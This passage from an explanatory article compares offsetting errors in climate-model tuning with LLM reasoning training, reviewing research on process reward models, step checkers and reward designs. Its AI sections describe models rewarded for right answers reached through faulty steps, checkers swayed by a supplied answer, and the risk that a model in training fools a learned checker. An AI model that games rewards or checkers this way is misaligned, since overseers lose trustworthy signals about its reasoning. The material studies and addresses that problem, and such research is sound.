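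Sometimes no combination of settings passes. If the ranges were wide enough and the emulator was accurate, the fault must then be in the model's formulas. Whether any combination passes also depends on how much error the modellers choose to accept. For example, a formula for a shop's bills might leave out delivery and have one setting, the share $k$ of the price that the customer pays. An order with a price of 80, a delivery fee of 5 and a correct bill of 65 fits perfectly if $k$ is 0.8125. A second order, with a price of 160 and the same fee, has a correct bill of 125, which requires $k$ to be about 0.78. If each bill has to be right to within 1, no value of $k$ works for both orders, so the formula has to change. If an error of 2 is acceptable, $k = 0.79$ works for both and the missing delivery charge goes unnoticed.

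### Extra clouds to make up for missing light

In *Investigating cloud–radiation error compensations stemming from climate model calibration*, Coulon-Decorzens, Hourdin and Villefranque used history matching to study how a known fault in one part of a model creates an error in another. The fault is ignoring light that travels sideways through clouds, as most climate models did until recently. When the sun is overhead, some of the light entering a cloud leaks out through its sides, so a radiation code that ignores this makes small cumulus clouds too bright by about 10 watts per square metre. When the sun is low, it lights up the sides of the clouds, and the same code makes them too dim by about the same amount. In between, at 40 to 50 degrees from overhead, the two effects cancel.

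The researchers used a radiation code that can run with or without sideways light. For a reference, they traced the paths of light through large-eddy simulations of cumulus clouds over land and over the tropical ocean. They first gave the code the correct clouds and varied only its settings for cloud geometry, such as how much the cloud layers overlap. Without sideways light, no combination of these settings could make up for the missing light and match the reference until the researchers raised the tolerance from 3.5 to 9 watts.

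They then let the clouds vary by running LMDZ as a single column and tuning 13 of its cloud and convection settings. They tuned these to match the reflected sunlight, but not the clouds themselves, in four cloud scenes, each with the sun overhead, at 44 degrees and at 77 degrees. They did this in 30 rounds of 130 runs, first with sideways light and then without it.

The best run that included sideways light matched every target to within 3.6 watts, and the cloud fraction in its cloudiest layer was off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Without sideways light, the largest error in reflected sunlight was 14.2 watts, and the cloud fraction was off by 9.4 points. The correct fractions were 3 to 11 per cent, so the model tuned without sideways light had on average more than twice as much cloud as it should have.

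The extra cloud made up for light missing at low sun. In one scene, with the sun 77 degrees from overhead, the code without sideways light calculated 20.5 watts too little reflection even when its clouds were correct. Adding cloud reduces that shortfall but increases the excess when the sun is overhead. A combination's score depends on its worst mismatch, so the best compromise makes the two errors equal in size. In round numbers, if the shortfall is 20 watts and the excess is 10, enough cloud to reflect 5 more watts at both angles gives errors of −15 and +15, and any more or less cloud would make one of them worse. The tuned runs had errors of about this size.

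Some of the extra cloud had a different cause. The researchers had taken the geometry settings from the code with sideways light, and that code had scored best when its cloud layers overlapped too much, so even the better code had offsetting errors. When they looked for geometry settings that worked both with and without sideways light, the best score worsened from 1.08 to 1.48 times the tolerance, but the cloud geometry became more realistic. They suggest the earlier score was a sign of overfitting, though they acknowledge that such settings may be meaningful only within one code.

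Using these compromise settings, they repeated the tuning with a different target, the average reflected sunlight over eight sun angles. The table gives the average errors of the best run in each case:

| Sideways light | Target | Error in the targets | Error in cloud fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Three separate angles | 2.8 watts | 4.4 points |
| Ignored | Three separate angles | 8.3 watts | 8.4 points |
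| Included | Average over angles | 0.3 watts | 3.7 points |
| Ignored | Average over angles | 0.8 watts | 4.8 points |

With the averaged target, the two versions produced almost the same clouds, though these were still not perfect. Ignoring sideways light changes the average by at most about 2 watts in these scenes, because the errors at high and low sun cancel. Extra cloud therefore did little to improve the match. The radiation code was no better than before, and its results at low sun moved further from the reference because that angle no longer counted separately.

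The errors that tuning compensates for thus depend on the target the modellers choose. The three separate angles tested the radiation code more strictly than the average did, but tuning to them made the modelled clouds less accurate, because the modellers could adjust the clouds and not the faulty part. Tuning to an average won't always prevent this. Near the poles the sun is low for much of the time, so tuning to sunlight reflected there could bring the extra cloud back.

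A more direct solution is to make cloud fraction a target as well, as in the two-stage tuning of LMDZ. Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues warn that the radiation error might then lead to a compensating error elsewhere. They also caution against applying their numbers to a global model, where many more processes could compensate for the error. They knew the fault in advance because they had introduced it, but modellers rarely have this knowledge when they tune a real model.

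### What automated tuning has achieved

Automated methods now work on models of the full global atmosphere. Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues adapted history matching for ICON, a German model, in *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model* (2025). They ran the model 30 times with different values of six settings, fitted an emulator to the results and used it to choose 30 more combinations. One of these brought both absorbed sunlight and emitted heat into the observed range, with a net balance between 0 and 1 watt per square metre.

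Bonnet and colleagues had more difficulty with the winds. In a further 80 ten-year runs, they varied ten settings but could not reduce the model's errors in high-altitude winds or in the force of the wind on the ocean. Over the Southern Ocean, the error in that force was about four times as large as in an older, hand-tuned version with a coarser grid. Winds vary so much from year to year that the effect of changing a setting is partly hidden. Overall, the result was comparable to hand tuning but not clearly better. The tuned model did match most of the quantities that the researchers had kept out of the tuning, such as rainfall and surface temperature, which suggests that they had not achieved a good balance by making everything else worse.

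Their version of the method also gives up a strength of the original, which can reveal a fault in the formulas by ruling out every combination. Their version leaves the tolerance out of the formula and adjusts the cut-off so that a fixed number of combinations always survives. For a later version of ICON, *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) used the approach of Bonnet and colleagues only for finding plausible ranges for the settings, then tuned within those ranges.

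In *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025) replaced ICON's formula for cloud cover with an equation that a machine-learning program had derived from high-resolution simulations. A search algorithm then adjusted 24 settings, using simulations that covered two days at first and a full year at the end. Errors in cloud cover were 76 per cent smaller over the Southern Ocean than with the old formula after the same kind of tuning, and 20 to 53 per cent smaller off the western coasts of several continents, where models usually have too little low cloud.

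This search is fast because it targets one best combination, but it doesn't show whether very different settings would do as well. In year-long runs, the researchers also could not get enough cloud over the south-eastern Pacific and an accurate energy balance at the same time. The formulas may still contain a fault, but the search could also have missed a combination that achieves both.

Tuning can improve a model's clouds without making it less accurate elsewhere. According to Eos' *Calibrating climate models with machine learning*, automated tuning of a NASA model improved its small cumulus clouds and its rainfall over the Amazon without worsening its radiation. ARM, a US government atmospheric research programme, reports that more realistic tuning of clouds in another model also improved features that the tuning did not target. It also made the model's clouds, rain and surface temperature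 much less sensitive to aerosols. The earlier settings had therefore affected both the model's present climate and its response to change.

### When a correct repair makes the score worse

When Grundner and colleagues first put the new equation into ICON, the model produced far too much cloud and its radiation was wrong, even though the equation had predicted cloud cover better than the old formula in separate tests. The model's other settings had suited the old formula. Retuning moved some of these settings in opposite directions in the two versions. For example, the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain went down with the new equation and up with the old formula.

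The version of ICON that the modellers started from already had offsetting errors. Its energy balance was reasonable only because it both absorbed too much sunlight and emitted too much heat. Correcting just one of these errors would have upset the balance.

A modeller who judged each repair by its immediate effect on the score would therefore reject many good ones. Hourdin, Williamson and colleagues propose a fairer standard, under which a new formula is better if at least one choice of its settings beats every choice for the old formula. Nobody can check every choice, but modellers can tune both versions with equal care before comparing them. Grundner and colleagues did this with a score that adds up how far each result lies outside its observed range, so zero is perfect. The new equation scored 1.77 and the old formula 3.52.

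This comparison takes a lot of work, since every repair requires a new round of tuning. It also depends on good measurements of the parts. In polar regions, measurements of cloud cover are uncertain by up to 15 per cent. Even globally, one of the runs by Bonnet and colleagues had about 1 per cent too little cloud according to one satellite record and 3 per cent too little according to another. Large-eddy simulations avoid gaps in the measurements, but they have errors too. Modellers estimate these errors by rerunning the simulations with different numerical methods and physical assumptions.

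### Tracing an error to its source

When the parts of a climate model disagree with the evidence, modellers still have to work out which part is at fault. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that this is impossible for models this complex, because the parts interact throughout a simulation, modellers build new parts to fit the existing ones, and later code depends on old makeshift fixes.

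*Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) describes cases where scientists found offsetting errors. At an American research centre, a model became too warm when its developers gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to the parts that produce clouds, which respond to aerosols.

Another case involved 15 atmospheric models run with observed sea surface temperatures, so errors in the heat reaching the ocean could not make the sea too warm or too cold. Scientists then calculated how the ocean would have to move heat to keep those temperatures steady. For some models, the heat had to move north across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. The scientists suspected the clouds because of earlier comparisons between models. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with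 observed ones, the direction was correct.

Scientists reached both diagnoses without a formula. O'Loughlin argues that they rely on physical reasoning and on a working knowledge of their models that they seldom write down. Much of what they know about a model's tuning stays at the centre that built it, which makes errors harder to trace when dozens of centres compare results. O'Loughlin suggests that modellers should compile a shared list of known errors and their likely causes.

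Modellers also need experience to decide how to search. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which was to make no more than one change at a time so that modellers can tell cause from effect. This works well for learning what a single part does, but it can miss two settings that offset each other, as the French hand tuning showed. Finding those requires changing several settings at once.

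O'Loughlin's cases are good evidence that diagnosis is possible, but weaker evidence that modellers can find offsetting errors, because both cases began with a visibly wrong result. When a total looks right, modellers have no obvious reason to start 300 reruns. The scientists who studied the 15 models found their clue only because they calculated a flow of heat that the models did not simulate.

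## Can a checker that reads each step find the errors?

Step checkers find many of the errors that an answer checker misses, but they also flag a lot of sound reasoning as wrong. Some are much worse at finding an error when the final answer is right, which is when an outcome reward misses it too. A step checker needs a source of correct verdicts on single steps, just as climate modellers need a trustworthy reference to test one part of a model.

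### Learning from human labels

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early one, trained at OpenAI. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to school competition problems, and people labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. After filtering, there were about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A second model based on GPT-4 then learned to predict the label at the end of each step.

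The researchers scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. If the checker gives the false discount in the delivery problem a 0.1 probability of being correct, the solution can't score more than 0.1, whatever follows. Developers can use such scores to choose among many solutions to the same problem, or as a process reward in training. Lightman and colleagues got the right answer to 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems by choosing the highest-scoring solution to each. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the solutions ranked highest by the checker had the right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers.

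Both results measure how often the final answer is right, so they don't show how well the checker recognizes flawed positives. The labelled data contained few of these, since only 14 per cent of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer. The researchers chose convincing solutions with wrong answers because a checker that rated one highly had to be mistaken about at least one step. The labellers could see the correct answer.

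A smaller experiment by Lightman and colleagues suggests that flawed positives do harm reward models. They trained some models to predict whether the final answer was right, and others to predict whether the large process reward model would accept the whole solution. The second group was noticeably better at choosing solutions with right answers. The researchers attribute this to the large model having labelled more accurately the solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

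### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic test. They cut a solution off after a step, had a model finish it $N$ times, and compared the resulting answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the correct answer $a^*$. The step then gets one of two labels:

$$\text{hard} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{soft} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}.$$

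Using eight continuations per step, the researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions without human readers. They also checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that, with four continuations, the hard labels were right for 86 per cent of them. The hard labels became less accurate with more continuations, which the researchers attributed to wrong steps being labelled correct.

The delivery problem shows how a wrong step can be labelled correct. Suppose a solution starts by miscalculating 25 per cent of 80 as 15. A continuation with no further mistakes reaches 70, but one that leaves out delivery reaches the correct answer, 65. If one continuation in eight leaves out delivery, the false discount gets a hard label of 1, the same as a correct step, and a soft label of 0.125.

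If each continuation reaches the right answer with probability $q$, the hard label from $N$ continuations is 1 with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. For $q = 0.1$, this is 34 per cent with four continuations, 57 per cent with eight and 81 per cent with sixteen. The soft label stays at 0.1 on average, so it is safer when errors cancel only by chance.

Neither label helps when the model has learned to make the two errors together. As the group of eight rollouts showed earlier, training on final answers can make a model more likely to leave out delivery after it has written the false discount. More of its continuations will then reach 65, which gives the false discount a better label. A model that used the method Berkeley criticized would reach the right answer every time, so its first error would get a soft label of 1. The last step of a flawed positive always gets the highest label, because the solution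 is complete and its answer is right. The labels therefore miss the same errors as the outcome reward, and so does a step checker trained on them.

Continuations can also make a correct step look wrong. Suppose a problem is so hard that the model reaches the right answer from a correct step only 5 per cent of the time. All eight continuations will then fail about two times in three, and the step will get a label of 0.

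### Finding errors behind right answers

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether checkers can locate errors in 3,400 solutions by 12 models. For each solution, a checker must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions. The researchers kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30 per cent.

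Of the 1,700 solutions with right answers, 521 had errors in their reasoning. The share with errors rose from 3.5 per cent on GSM8K to 51.8 per cent on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used ProcessBench, which their Qwen team at Alibaba had built, to compare three ways of labelling steps. They trained one checker on labels from continuations and another on the same 860,000 solutions with labels from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, that judged each step directly. They trained a third on about 264,000 samples from the human-labelled data that OpenAI had released. ProcessBench scores combine a checker's accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, so a checker can't score well by flagging everything. The checker trained on continuation labels scored 40.1, the one trained on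 the model's judgements 46.5, and the one trained on human labels 56.5, although the human-labelled set was the smallest.

The ranking reversed when the researchers used each checker to choose the best of eight solutions and graded only the final answer, with averages of 65.9, 65.3 and 64.9 per cent. These differences are small, but they show why the usual test is misleading. A checker gets credit for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed steps, and none for noticing the flaws. Four publicly available checkers gave the final step the lowest score in a solution more than 40 per cent of the time, so they were often judging the answer more than the steps.

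Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping a solution only if the continuations and the judging model agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40 per cent of the solutions. In the delivery problem, the judging model should flag the false discount, but the continuations may not. The filter would then discard the solution, which keeps a false label out of the training data but also prevents the checker from learning from this example.

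The table shows how often checkers trained on different labels identified the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions. It combines the results for the three harder problem sets and leaves out GSM8K, which has only seven flawed positives.

| Training labels | Solutions with wrong answers | Flawed positives |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations, from *Math-Shepherd* | 11% | 4% |
| Human labels, from OpenAI | 38% | 33% |
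| Continuations and judge in agreement | 60% | 56% |
| The same, with a larger checker | 69% | 66% |

For three of these checkers, a right answer made the error only slightly harder to find. The checker trained only on continuations found errors about a third as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong. This would be expected if it had learned to accept any step that leads to the right answer. The training sets also differed in their problems and in the models that wrote the solutions, so the labels may not be the only cause of the difference.

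The best of the four models, with 72 billion parameters, also flagged 16 per cent of the fully correct solutions in these sets. If one in 20 solutions with the right answer contained an error, about one in five of the model's flags on such solutions would be justified.

Ding and colleagues studied this problem with FlawedPositiveBench, which uses only the ProcessBench solutions with right answers. They measured each checker's recall (the share of flawed solutions it flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). Two of the judges that flagged trivial faults, the same 72-billion-parameter checker and the small general model Qwen3-4B, had high recall but low precision.

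To make the small model less critical, Ding and colleagues trained it further on solutions with correct final answers that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had labelled. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. Because a checker can correctly guess that a solution is flawed without finding the flaw, the researchers subtracted up to 1 from the reward for a correctly flagged solution, depending on how far the step that the checker named was from the real error. The resulting checker did better than Qwen3-32B on both tests.

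### Does each step make the answer easier to predict?

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, propose an alternative that needs neither human labels nor continuations. They train a second model to predict the correct answer $y$ from a partial solution. If $x_j$ is the solution up to step $j$, the information gain of that step is

$$\log p(y \mid x_j) - \log p(y \mid x_{j-1}).$$

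A useful step should make the correct answer more predictable and give a positive gain. A wrong step should give a gain of zero or less.

In one test, Meta's Llama 3 8B was asked to calculate $3x$, $2y$ and $3x + 2y$ for numbers up to 100,000. It usually failed at the final addition, so continuations from the first two steps rarely reached the right answer even when those steps were correct. As a result, the *Math-Shepherd* method wrongly flagged 86 per cent of correct steps. Information gain wrongly flagged only 2 per cent, but it found only about half of the wrong steps. On the human-labelled steps from OpenAI, information gain classified 74 per cent correctly, against 69 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers.

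This method handles correct steps that look wrong, but not errors that cancel. It assumes that once a model attempts a kind of step it can't do, nothing it writes afterwards carries further information about the correct answer. Compensating errors violate this assumption. The last step of the faulty delivery solution states the correct answer, 65, so that step would get a large positive gain even though it doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

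A consistent error can also be informative. A model that always takes 18.75 per cent instead of 25 writes a discount of 15 for a price of 80 and 30 for a price of 160. Each wrong discount corresponds to exactly one right discount, so the second model could learn to predict the correct answer from the wrong discount. Ton and colleagues did not test for this. In their controlled experiment on GSM8K, GPT-4 always multiplied incorrectly, but they arranged the data so that every solution with a multiplication had a wrong answer.

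### What happens when the checker knows the answer?

Problems used for RLVR come with a correct answer, and showing it to the checker might help. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on their 237 physics solutions. They asked eight models to report whether each solution contained an error and, if so, in which step it first appeared. The models were given each solution without the correct answer, then with the answer presented as an unverified suggestion, and then with the answer presented as known to be correct. The instructions for the last condition warned that a solution can reach the right answer despite an earlier false step.

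When checkers were not given the answer, the two best were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable flagged 73 per cent of the solutions with errors and 4 per cent of those without. Gemini flagged 77 per cent and 18 per cent, respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97 per cent of the solutions with errors but also 92 per cent of those without, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two groups.

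The averages for all eight checkers show where the correct answer helped:

| Solutions | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, with an error | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer, no error | 34% | 24% |

Giving the checkers the correct answer raised error detection by 29.9 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong. For flawed positives, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, detection fell by 8.3 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the fall may be due to chance, but there is no evidence of a gain. The checkers became more willing to accept any solution with a right answer, which reduced false alarms on sound solutions and probably caused them to miss some flawed ones.

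Overall scores hide how poorly checkers find errors in solutions with right answers. When the checkers had the correct answer, their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed) rose from 63.7 to 79.6 per cent overall. On solutions with right answers, it rose only from 58.6 to 59.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A program that compared final answers without reading any steps would score 88.8 per cent on the full set, better than any of the eight models without the answer, but it would miss every flawed solution with a right answer.

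The checkers were also much better at noticing that a solution contained an error than at locating it. On average, they identified the exact first error in 26 per cent of flawed solutions without the answer and 38 per cent with it. They also flagged a step after the first error more often, which would make sense if they had worked backwards from a wrong conclusion.

Yeadon and colleagues tested how much the answer given to the checkers influenced their verdicts by changing that answer while keeping the solutions the same. They used seven of the checkers, leaving out Kimi K3 because its settings did not allow repeatable results. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they told the checkers that each solution's answer was correct. The share of these solutions that the checkers flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they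 were given no answer. Fable flagged 83 per cent of the solutions when given no answer and 19 per cent when given the wrong one.

In 177 cases, a checker had identified the exact first error without seeing an answer. The same checker passed only 2 of these solutions when it was given the true answer, but 98 when it was given a false answer that matched the solution's.

The researchers then took 50 sound solutions and told the checker that another model's wrong answer was correct. The flagging rate rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 83 per cent of the 199 newly flagged cases, the checker blamed a sound step in the middle of the solution.

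Relying on a trusted answer is reasonable, since a mismatch is good evidence of an error somewhere. But if a step checker is meant to supplement an outcome reward, its performance on solutions with right answers matters most, because the outcome reward already catches wrong answers. Having the checkers commit to a verdict before they saw the true answer helped somewhat. Under this condition, they identified the exact first error in 42 per cent of flawed solutions, the highest rate in any condition. Of the solutions they had passed before seeing the true answer, they reversed their verdicts after seeing it on 94 per cent of those with wrong answers, but on only 18 per cent of the flawed solutions with right answers. The checkers were less accurate when they read one step at a time, with later steps hidden, than when they read the whole solution.

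The flawed-positive results depend on only 24 solutions, and in 22 the error did not undermine the argument. In the other two, average detection fell from 88 to 56 per cent when the checkers had the answer, but two solutions are too few to support a conclusion. The answer-swapping results are stronger evidence because they compare verdicts on the same solutions, and the verdicts of all seven checkers shifted in the same direction.

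### Proofs that a computer checks

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a learned step checker brings back weaknesses that answer checking had removed. The checker is opaque, and a model in training may find ways to fool it. The paper instead uses programs to check whether each operation meets a specification written in advance.

For mathematics, the strictest check of this kind is a formal proof in a language such as Lean. The solver writes every step in a precise notation, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Two false steps therefore cannot cancel inside a proof, because Lean would reject the first one, such as a claim that 25 per cent of 80 is 15.

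However, someone or something has to translate the question into Lean, and the proof checker doesn't check whether the translation is faithful. If the translation declares all the numbers in the delivery problem to be whole numbers and writes the discount as 80 × (25/100), Lean rounds 25/100 down to 0 and will accept a proof that the customer pays 85. Errors in the translation can also cancel. If it gives the discount as 18.75 per cent and omits delivery, the formal statement becomes 80 × 0.8125 = 65, which has a valid proof and matches the reference answer. To find the errors, a reader would have to compare the formal statement with the original question.

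Lean can also supply labels for checkers that read ordinary text. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a written solution into Lean and labels the step according to whether Lean accepts the translation. In one of its published examples, it labels a correct step incorrect. The step used the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but the translation referred to this theorem in a form that the installed version of Lean's mathematics library did not accept.

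A checker trained this way may also be stricter than human annotators. *LeanPRM* marks the first step without a justification, whereas in ProcessBench a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Three successive copies of one *LeanPRM* checker placed 158, 236 and then 379 flags before the first error marked by annotators. The different standards could explain this, but the researchers had not checked how many of the early flags marked real gaps.

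## What happens when sound steps are rewarded as well as right answers?

In several experiments, rewarding sound steps as well as right answers led models to reach more of their right answers through sound steps, and usually improved accuracy somewhat. But the reward designs differ in which errors they penalize, and some still give the full reward to right answers reached through flawed steps.

An outcome reward treats every step in a solution alike, so it rewards wrong steps when the final answer is right and penalises correct steps when the answer is wrong. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured both problems in 1,000 solutions by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It found that 18.2 per cent of the steps were wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9 per cent were correct in solutions with wrong answers. Only a design that stops rewarding the wrong steps acts directly on compensating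 errors, since no longer penalising the correct ones mainly helps a model learn from its failures.

### A fixed penalty for flawed positives

Ding and colleagues keep the outcome reward but subtract a penalty $\lambda$ when their checker flags a solution with the right answer:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer, sound steps} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{right answer, flawed steps} \\ -1 & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

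They set $\lambda$ to 1, so a flawed positive earns 0. In the earlier group of eight attempts at the delivery problem, this lowers the mean reward from 0 to −0.125 and the standard deviation from 1 to 0.93. The advantages change as follows:

| Rollouts | Answer | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sound | 65 | +1 | +1.21 |
| 1 with both errors | 65 | +1 | +0.13 |
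| 4 wrong | 60, 70, 70, 85 | −1 | −0.94 |

The faulty delivery solution now gets one ninth as much credit as a sound one. The false discount of 15 also appears in the two rollouts that answer 70, and its total credit falls from −1 to −1.75.

A flawed positive's advantage becomes negative once the group's mean reward exceeds $1-\lambda$. If $s$ is the share of sound rollouts with right answers and $w$ the share with wrong answers, the mean is $s + (1-\lambda)(1-s-w) - w$, and the condition simplifies to

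$$\frac{s}{w} > \frac{2}{\lambda} - 1.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, training starts to discourage flawed positives when sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones. Ding and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ because they think flawed positives help a model that can't yet solve a problem properly. The group above has three sound rollouts and four wrong ones, so training doesn't yet discourage its flawed positive. If one of the wrong rollouts were sound instead, the flawed positive would get −0.13, whereas the outcome reward alone would give it +0.77.

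The penalty can help even before that point. In the earlier softmax model, the score of each kind of output changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. Suppose 14 per cent of rollouts are sound, 27 per cent are flawed positives and the rest are wrong. With an outcome reward of 1 or −1, the rates are 0.17 for sound solutions and 0.32 for flawed positives, so the flawed positives pull further ahead. With the penalty, the rates are 0.20 and 0.12, so sound solutions start to catch up. This assumes the checker makes no mistakes.

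Ding and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one with the penalty and one without. The penalty raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.4 per cent on the 2024 AIME and from 29.5 to 33.5 per cent on the 2025 AIME. It also raised accuracy on programming problems from 28.6 to 33.6 per cent, although the researchers trained the model on mathematics.

| Flawed share of right answers | Without penalty | With penalty |
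|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Qwen3-32B produced the judgments behind these figures and had also labelled the checker's training data, so the trained model may have learned partly to avoid what this judge marks as flawed. People also read 20 solutions with right answers from each version on each of the three sets. They found flaws in 15 of 60 without the penalty and 9 of 60 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The small improvement on GPQA-Diamond is unsurprising, since a model can often pick the right option without a sound argument.

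The researchers also varied the penalty when training the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B. (For two of the settings, their table prints $1-\lambda$ where it should print $\lambda$.)

| $\lambda$ | Ratio of sound to wrong rollouts at the switch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No switch | 32.1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 36.8 |
| 4/3 | 1/2 | 39.6 |

The strictest setting did best, so the rule that led to $\lambda = 1$ is at most a reasonable default. These results also weaken the argument for tolerating flawed positives early in training, but they don't show what a still larger penalty would do.

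### A marking scheme for each problem

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with one based on rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, with criteria aimed at the types of flaw the researchers had found. A rubric might require a solution to check that a divisor is not zero, or to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases. A small reward model then used the problem and its rubric to score each solution from 0 to 10, and this score divided by 10 was the reward.

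A rubric for the delivery problem might give 4 marks for the discount, 2 for subtracting it, 3 for adding delivery and 1 for a correct final answer. The faulty delivery solution would get 3 of the 10 marks, a reward of 0.3. A solution that took the discount as 20 but left out delivery would get 6 marks, a reward of 0.6, despite its wrong answer. An outcome reward would rank the first solution higher because its final answer is correct.

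Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, once with an outcome reward and once with rubrics. They measured Verified Pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it was 26.7 per cent with the outcome reward and 62.6 per cent with the rubrics. Ordinary Pass@1024, which ignores the reasoning, was 57.9 per cent with the outcome reward and 83.9 per cent with the rubrics. Much of the improvement therefore came from reaching right answers on more problems, but the gap between the two measures also shrank, from 31.2 to 21.3 points.

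The verified figures may be too high for both models, because Gemini missed about 3 per cent of flawed solutions in the comparison with human annotators. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem 50 times, always by faulty reasoning, and Gemini's misses are independent, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one attempt passes. Gemini also wrote the rubrics and scored the examples used to train the reward model, though the human check found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model.

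The types of flaw changed as well:

| Type of flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps, which are unexplained jumps to a correct result, fell by 71 per cent. Outcome irrelevance, the type that includes most compensating errors, rose by 76 per cent. Mang and colleagues plausibly attribute the rise to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small slips that don't change the answer. They did not count compensating errors separately, so these errors may have become more common even as reasoning improved overall.

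Flaws survive partly because the reward model misses many of them. Of the solutions it scored 10 out of 10, 17.6 per cent were flawed.

### Credit for the steps before the first error

A third design gives credit for the sound part of a failed attempt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88 per cent began with at least one correct step. On average, the first error came about a third of the way through.

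Their method uses a process reward model only to find the first wrong step in a solution with a wrong answer. Before centring, each token $t$ has the value

$$A_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{the answer is right} \\ \alpha & \text{the answer is wrong and } t \text{ comes before the first error} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. The algorithm averages these values over each rollout, then subtracts the mean of the group's averages from every token's value.

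If sound steps make up half of the rollout that answers 60 in the delivery group, that rollout averages 0.25. The four rollouts with right answers average 1 and the other three average 0, so the group mean is 0.53. The correct discount in the rollout that answers 60 then gets −0.03, instead of the −0.5 it would get with no credit for sound steps. But the faulty delivery solution gets +0.47 on every step, the same as a sound one. The method does not check solutions with right answers, so it does nothing about flawed positives.

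Rewarding sound steps as well as right answers raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight sets of competition and science problems from 33.7 per cent with ordinary GRPO to 35.4 per cent, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 36.6 to 38.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues did not report how many of the right answers had sound reasoning.

They also tested a simpler method that mixes the average step score with the outcome reward. Unlike their own method, this one can lower the reward of a flawed positive, but it did worse than ordinary GRPO on all three models they trained. They suspect that raw step scores are too biased to serve as rewards, whereas the position of the first error is easier to check.

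Giving wrong solutions bonuses for their reasoning steps can systematically favour fluent but incorrect reasoning, according to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper proposes subtracting the average bonus for wrong solutions to a problem from each wrong solution's bonus. This still ranks the wrong solutions against one another but doesn't raise their average reward.

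### Rewarding reasoning that the model uses

Yu and colleagues took a different approach, adding one of their two measures of reasoning to the outcome reward:

$$r = r_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

SR (sufficiency) is 1 if the steps alone are enough to determine the answer, and CIR (causal importance) measures how much the model's answer depends on them. Calculating CIR after every token would be slow, so the researchers cut each chain of thought at only ten points.

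With both weights set to 1, each reward raised its own measure and generally the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same. Because a model could raise SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, the researchers also calculated a stricter version after deleting any paraphrase of the question. This version rose as well.

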